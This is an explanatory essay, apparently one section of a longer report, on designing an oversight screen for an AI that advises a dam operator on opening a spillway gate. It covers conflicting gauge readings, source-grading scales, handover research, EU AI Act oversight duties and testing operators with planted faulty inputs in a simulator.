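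The software calculated the 91% from gauge A's reading, so the figure applies only if gauge A is right. The US directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. That rule is still in force; according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the director reapproved the standards in June 2023. The directive's term for 91% is "very likely", so the screen could say, "If the level is 119.6 m, the gate very likely needs to open. Confidence in the level is low because the gauges conflict."

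### The advice under each gauge

The software can rerun its calculation with gauge B's reading, but it must also restart the forecast from gauge B, or gauge A's figure would still influence the result. Suppose the reservoir's safe limit is 120.5 metres and the water is rising 0.3 to 0.6 metres an hour.

| | If gauge A is right | If gauge B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Level compared with 119.0 m | 0.6 m above | 0.7 m below |
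| Advice | Open the gate | Keep it closed |
| If the operator opens it | The level stays within the limit | Water goes to waste, and campers could drown |
| If she keeps it closed | The level passes the limit between 15:30 and 17:00 | Nothing goes wrong this afternoon |

If the two gauges are equally likely to be the faulty one, opening the gate has about a 46% chance of being right, half the 91% shown on the first screen.

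The conflict matters only because the gauge readings are on opposite sides of 119.0 metres. If gauge B had shown 119.2 metres, the readings would still differ, but both would lead to the same recommendation. The screen should show that kind of difference without stopping the operator.

### Ten minutes to read a painted scale

The operator could make several checks, and some would be a waste of time.

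| Check | Time | Could it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the forecast again | 1 minute | No, because it starts from gauge A |
| Compare the last six hours of both gauges | 1 minute | Perhaps, if one shows a sudden jump, but a slow drift would be hard to see |
| Get a newer radar picture | 3 minutes | No, but it shows how long she can wait |
| Phone the campsite warden | 5 minutes | Yes, if anyone is there |
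| Send a colleague to read the scale painted on the dam | 10 minutes | Yes, because it shows directly whether the water is above 119.0 m |
| Repair gauge C | 2 hours | Yes, but probably too late |

The painted scale is the best check of the level because it shares no wiring or software with either gauge. The operator can phone the warden while her colleague walks to the scale, so the two checks together take ten minutes.

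If gauge A is right, the water will rise another 5 to 10 centimetres while she waits those ten minutes. The gate needs half an hour to open far enough to stop the rise, so she has to start opening it by 15:00 in the heaviest rain, or by 16:30 if the rain eases. She should use the 15:00 deadline until she has a newer radar picture. Both deadlines leave her time to read the scale.

In general, a check is worth making if *p* × *L* is greater than *W*, where *p* is the chance that the check will reverse the decision, *L* is the loss that a reversal would avoid, and *W* is the loss caused by the delay. If the operator would otherwise open the gate, *p* is about a half. Reading the scale is then worthwhile unless a ten-minute delay would cause more than half the loss of a needless release.

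### When to approve, hold or reject

The dam's owner could set these rules:

- **Approve** when a verified reading puts the water above 119.0 metres and someone has confirmed today that the campsite is empty. On an ordinary day, two independent gauges would be enough to verify the level.
- **Hold** while either fact is unverified and there is still time to open the gate safely. If there are people at the campsite, the hold continues while the warden moves them.
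- **Reject** when a verified reading puts the water at or below 119.0 metres.

The old radar picture affects only the deadline. It does not trigger a hold, because a newer one would not show whether the level is above 119.0 metres.

A hold keeps the gate closed, which is itself dangerous if gauge A is right. The owner therefore has to decide in advance what happens if nobody has read the scale by 15:00. One option is to sound the siren along the river and open the gate partway. Agreeing on the rule beforehand avoids a last-minute argument, as it does with collision warnings in aircraft. Overriding the hold before 15:00 should require a named person and a written reason, or staff could dismiss it as easily as commanders reportedly dismissed the alerts before the Minab strike.

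Holding every recommendation that scores below some threshold would make the number of holds depend heavily on technical details, although the rule would be simpler. In Yorke's test, the eight set-ups were right between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time, yet the same threshold sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of their answers to a reviewer. Part of that range arose because Yorke took some scores from a point before the model had given its answer. The dam recommendation, at 91%, would pass many thresholds anyway.

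The finished screen has eight lines:

| Spillway advice, 14:00 | |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Open the gate, but only if the level is above 119.0 m |
| Level | **Conflict:** gauge A 119.6 m at 13:58, gauge B 118.3 m at 13:56 |
| Not independent | The forecast starts from gauge A |
| Assumed | Campsite empty, from calendar, no check today |
| Old or missing | Rain radar from 13:20, gauge C silent since 11:20 |
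| Before approval | Read the painted scale (10 min) and phone the campsite (5 min) |
| Latest safe opening | 15:00, or later if new radar shows less rain |
| Options | Reject now, or enter both checks to unlock approval |

### Grading the gauge and the reading separately

Intelligence services have long graded a source separately from what it reports. NATO's scale, which grew out of a British naval system from the Second World War, gives the source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge. The report itself gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge. A "B2" is a probably true report from a usually reliable source. Raters must consider the two grades independently, according to a text of the rules that Dragos submitted to a working group.

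For the dam, the letter would reflect a gauge's past record and the number today's other evidence. Both gauges might earn a B, but the numbers are harder to assign. Under the rules, a report that positively contradicts earlier information gets a 5, or "improbable". Gauge A's reading came two minutes after gauge B's, so a strict rater would give it a 5 merely because it arrived second. A rater who did not know where the forecast came from might instead count it as confirmation from another source and give gauge A's reading a 1.

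In practice, raters tend to merge the two grades. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains how likely a report with a given letter was to carry a given number, and the reverse. About three-quarters treated the grades as closely linked. When the captains judged whether a report was true, the number influenced them much more than the letter. Samet also cites an Army field exercise in which matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3, made up 87% of ratings, and B2 alone made up 74%. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) reports that officers in experiments gave the report's credibility more weight than the source's reliability, and did not separate facts from interpretations.

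A matching letter and number isn't necessarily a mistake, because good sources usually send true reports. But if raters give nearly everything a B2, the number adds very little to the letter. Instructions may not solve this. In another study that Samet cites, officers on an intelligence course chose a different number from their instructors about half the time, and a step-by-step flow chart did not help.

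Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single probability that the report is true. For gauge A's reading, that probability would be about 50%, which would hide the conflict between the gauges. Software can keep the grades separate more easily than a person can, because it can calculate a gauge's record from old inspections without looking at today's reading. Plain words would also be clearer than a code, for example "Gauge A matched the painted scale in 48 of the last 50 weekly checks. Gauge B contradicts it today."

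### Keeping both readings in the record

Software that combines sources often has to handle contradictions before anyone sees them. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stores both conflicting values and flags them. Thirteen students played a game in which they fetched medicines and messages for five patients, then wrote a report for whoever would take over. The system compared each report with the game's log and labelled every fact as confirmed by both, found in only one, or in conflict.

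Bishop and colleagues estimated how much effort a successor would waste by acting on false statements. The median was 136 units for the students' own reports, 180 for reports by a small language model given both sources in a single prompt, and 46 when the same model worked from the labelled facts. But with a newer and stronger model, the single prompt did as well as the labelled facts. Nobody tested whether a successor would do better with any of these reports.

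A better model may therefore make fewer errors without this machinery, but the reader still has no record of which conflicts it settled or how. Bishop and colleagues' system stores that record, but its finished reports do not show the labels, so a successor would not see the conflicts either. The dam screen has to display those labels.

The system also removes facts that later events have replaced, so a patient who has received a medicine no longer appears to need it. This works for deliveries, but a similar rule that kept only the newest water level would delete gauge B's reading because it is two minutes older, and the operator would not see the conflict.

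On average, 35% of the clauses in the students' reports contained advice or lessons from experience that a log could not record. An operator going off shift might know that gauge B sticks after a thunderstorm. The screen should have room for her note, labelled as unverified.

### Is eight lines too much?

One objection is that an operator under pressure will not read eight lines, and that more information could make her decisions worse. Earlier experiments support this objection. Explanations made Theta's wrong answers more persuasive, and the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

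The first page should contain only lines that could change the decision. Bishop and colleagues compared a full handover report with a short one that concentrated on unfinished tasks. They estimated that the short report was about as useful, although it contained fewer of the available facts, and about 70% more useful per unit of length. For the dam, the gauges' serial numbers and the forecast's method can go on a second page, but the conflicting evidence has to stay on the first because most of Theta's users never opened a link.

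In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave 12 people with marking experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 test answers. Most began by re-marking everything themselves, but found this inefficient and frustrating. One blamed the layout, which looked like a stack of exams and brought back old habits. The participants wanted a clear statement of their job, some insight into how the AI had reached its marks, and ways to find the cases that most needed their attention. Two of the four groups designed a screen with no accept or reject decision for each answer. That suits marking, where an overseer can check a sample, but a dam operator has a single decision to make. The study did not measure whether the designs helped people find errors.

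The screen could also make the operator think before she approves, for instance by requiring her to estimate the level before she sees the advice. But committing first can leave people too attached to their own answer, which may be why participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* were reluctant to take correct advice. Extra work can also discourage people from correcting errors, as in the experiment that the International AI Safety Report describes.

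Asking the dam operator to enter the number on the painted scale is a better use of her effort than asking her to tick a box saying "I have considered the evidence", which would add a click but no information. She can't honestly enter the number until someone has looked at the water.

### What EU law requires and leaves open

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of water and electricity. Software that advises on the spillway of a hydroelectric dam could well count as such a component. The Act less clearly covers software for a dam that only controls floods.

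Article 13 requires the companies that provide such systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and limitations, the arrangements for human oversight and, where appropriate, the input data it needs. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

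These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as water and electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Article 13 mostly requires information about the system in general, so a provider could supply excellent instructions while the operator's screen showed only "Open the gate, 91%". Article 14 is closer to her situation, but neither article expressly requires the screen to show when observations were made, whether sources share an origin, or where they conflict. Neither sets a maximum age for data or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

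The Act is more specific about certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For these, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it does not require them to use different evidence.

Yorke examined 18 EU documents and 19 British ones on AI in public services, and found that both sets call for testing and oversight. Their reporting expectations do not consistently cover shared errors or how cases reach a reviewer. The EU documents require substantial testing from providers but leave them important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough. Some of this freedom is justified, because data recent enough for managing a reservoir could be fatally old in a cockpit. But a provider that sets its own standard should have to show that operators can meet it.

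### Planting errors to test the screen

The dam's owner could test the new screen by putting faulty inputs into a training simulator, where no real gate moves. The harmless cases in the last row matter as much as the faults.

| Planted input | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Gauge A's message arrived at 13:58, but the reading dates from 09:00 | Hold |
| Copied | Gauge B is out of service, and a regional feed repeats gauge A's reading | Hold |
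| Conflicting | The gauges are on opposite sides of 119.0 m | Hold |
| Harmless | The gauges differ by 0.4 m, but both are above 119.0 m and the campsite is verified empty | Approve |

The test should measure the share of faults that operators detect, the share of sound recommendations they hold needlessly, and the time they take. These figures should be read together, because an operator could catch every fault by holding every recommendation, or finish fastest by approving them all. The testers should also ask operators why they held a recommendation, because someone who distrusts the software in general may hold a faulty one without noticing the copied reading.

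Suppose 10 of every 1,000 recommendations contain a serious fault, and operators detect 8 of them but needlessly hold 5% of the sound ones, or about 50. The 58 ten-minute checks take just under ten hours and stop eight bad decisions, which is little work when there is a campsite below the dam. If operators held 30% of the sound recommendations, they would make about 300 needless checks and might start entering numbers without looking at the scale.

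Planted faults should be rare, because operators who expect one in every second case will check much more carefully than on a normal shift, but rare faults make the test slow. An operator who catches all 20 planted faults could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence, so the owner would need to combine results from many operators. The owner also needs to repeat the test after any major software update.

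Testing three groups of operators would make the results much more informative. The first would use the original score-only screen, and the second would use the eight-line screen with its hold. The third would use the original screen plus a hold that lifts only when someone enters the reading from the painted scale and confirms that the campsite is empty. If the third group does as well as the second, the hold accounts for most of the benefit, and the owner could leave out several of the eight lines.
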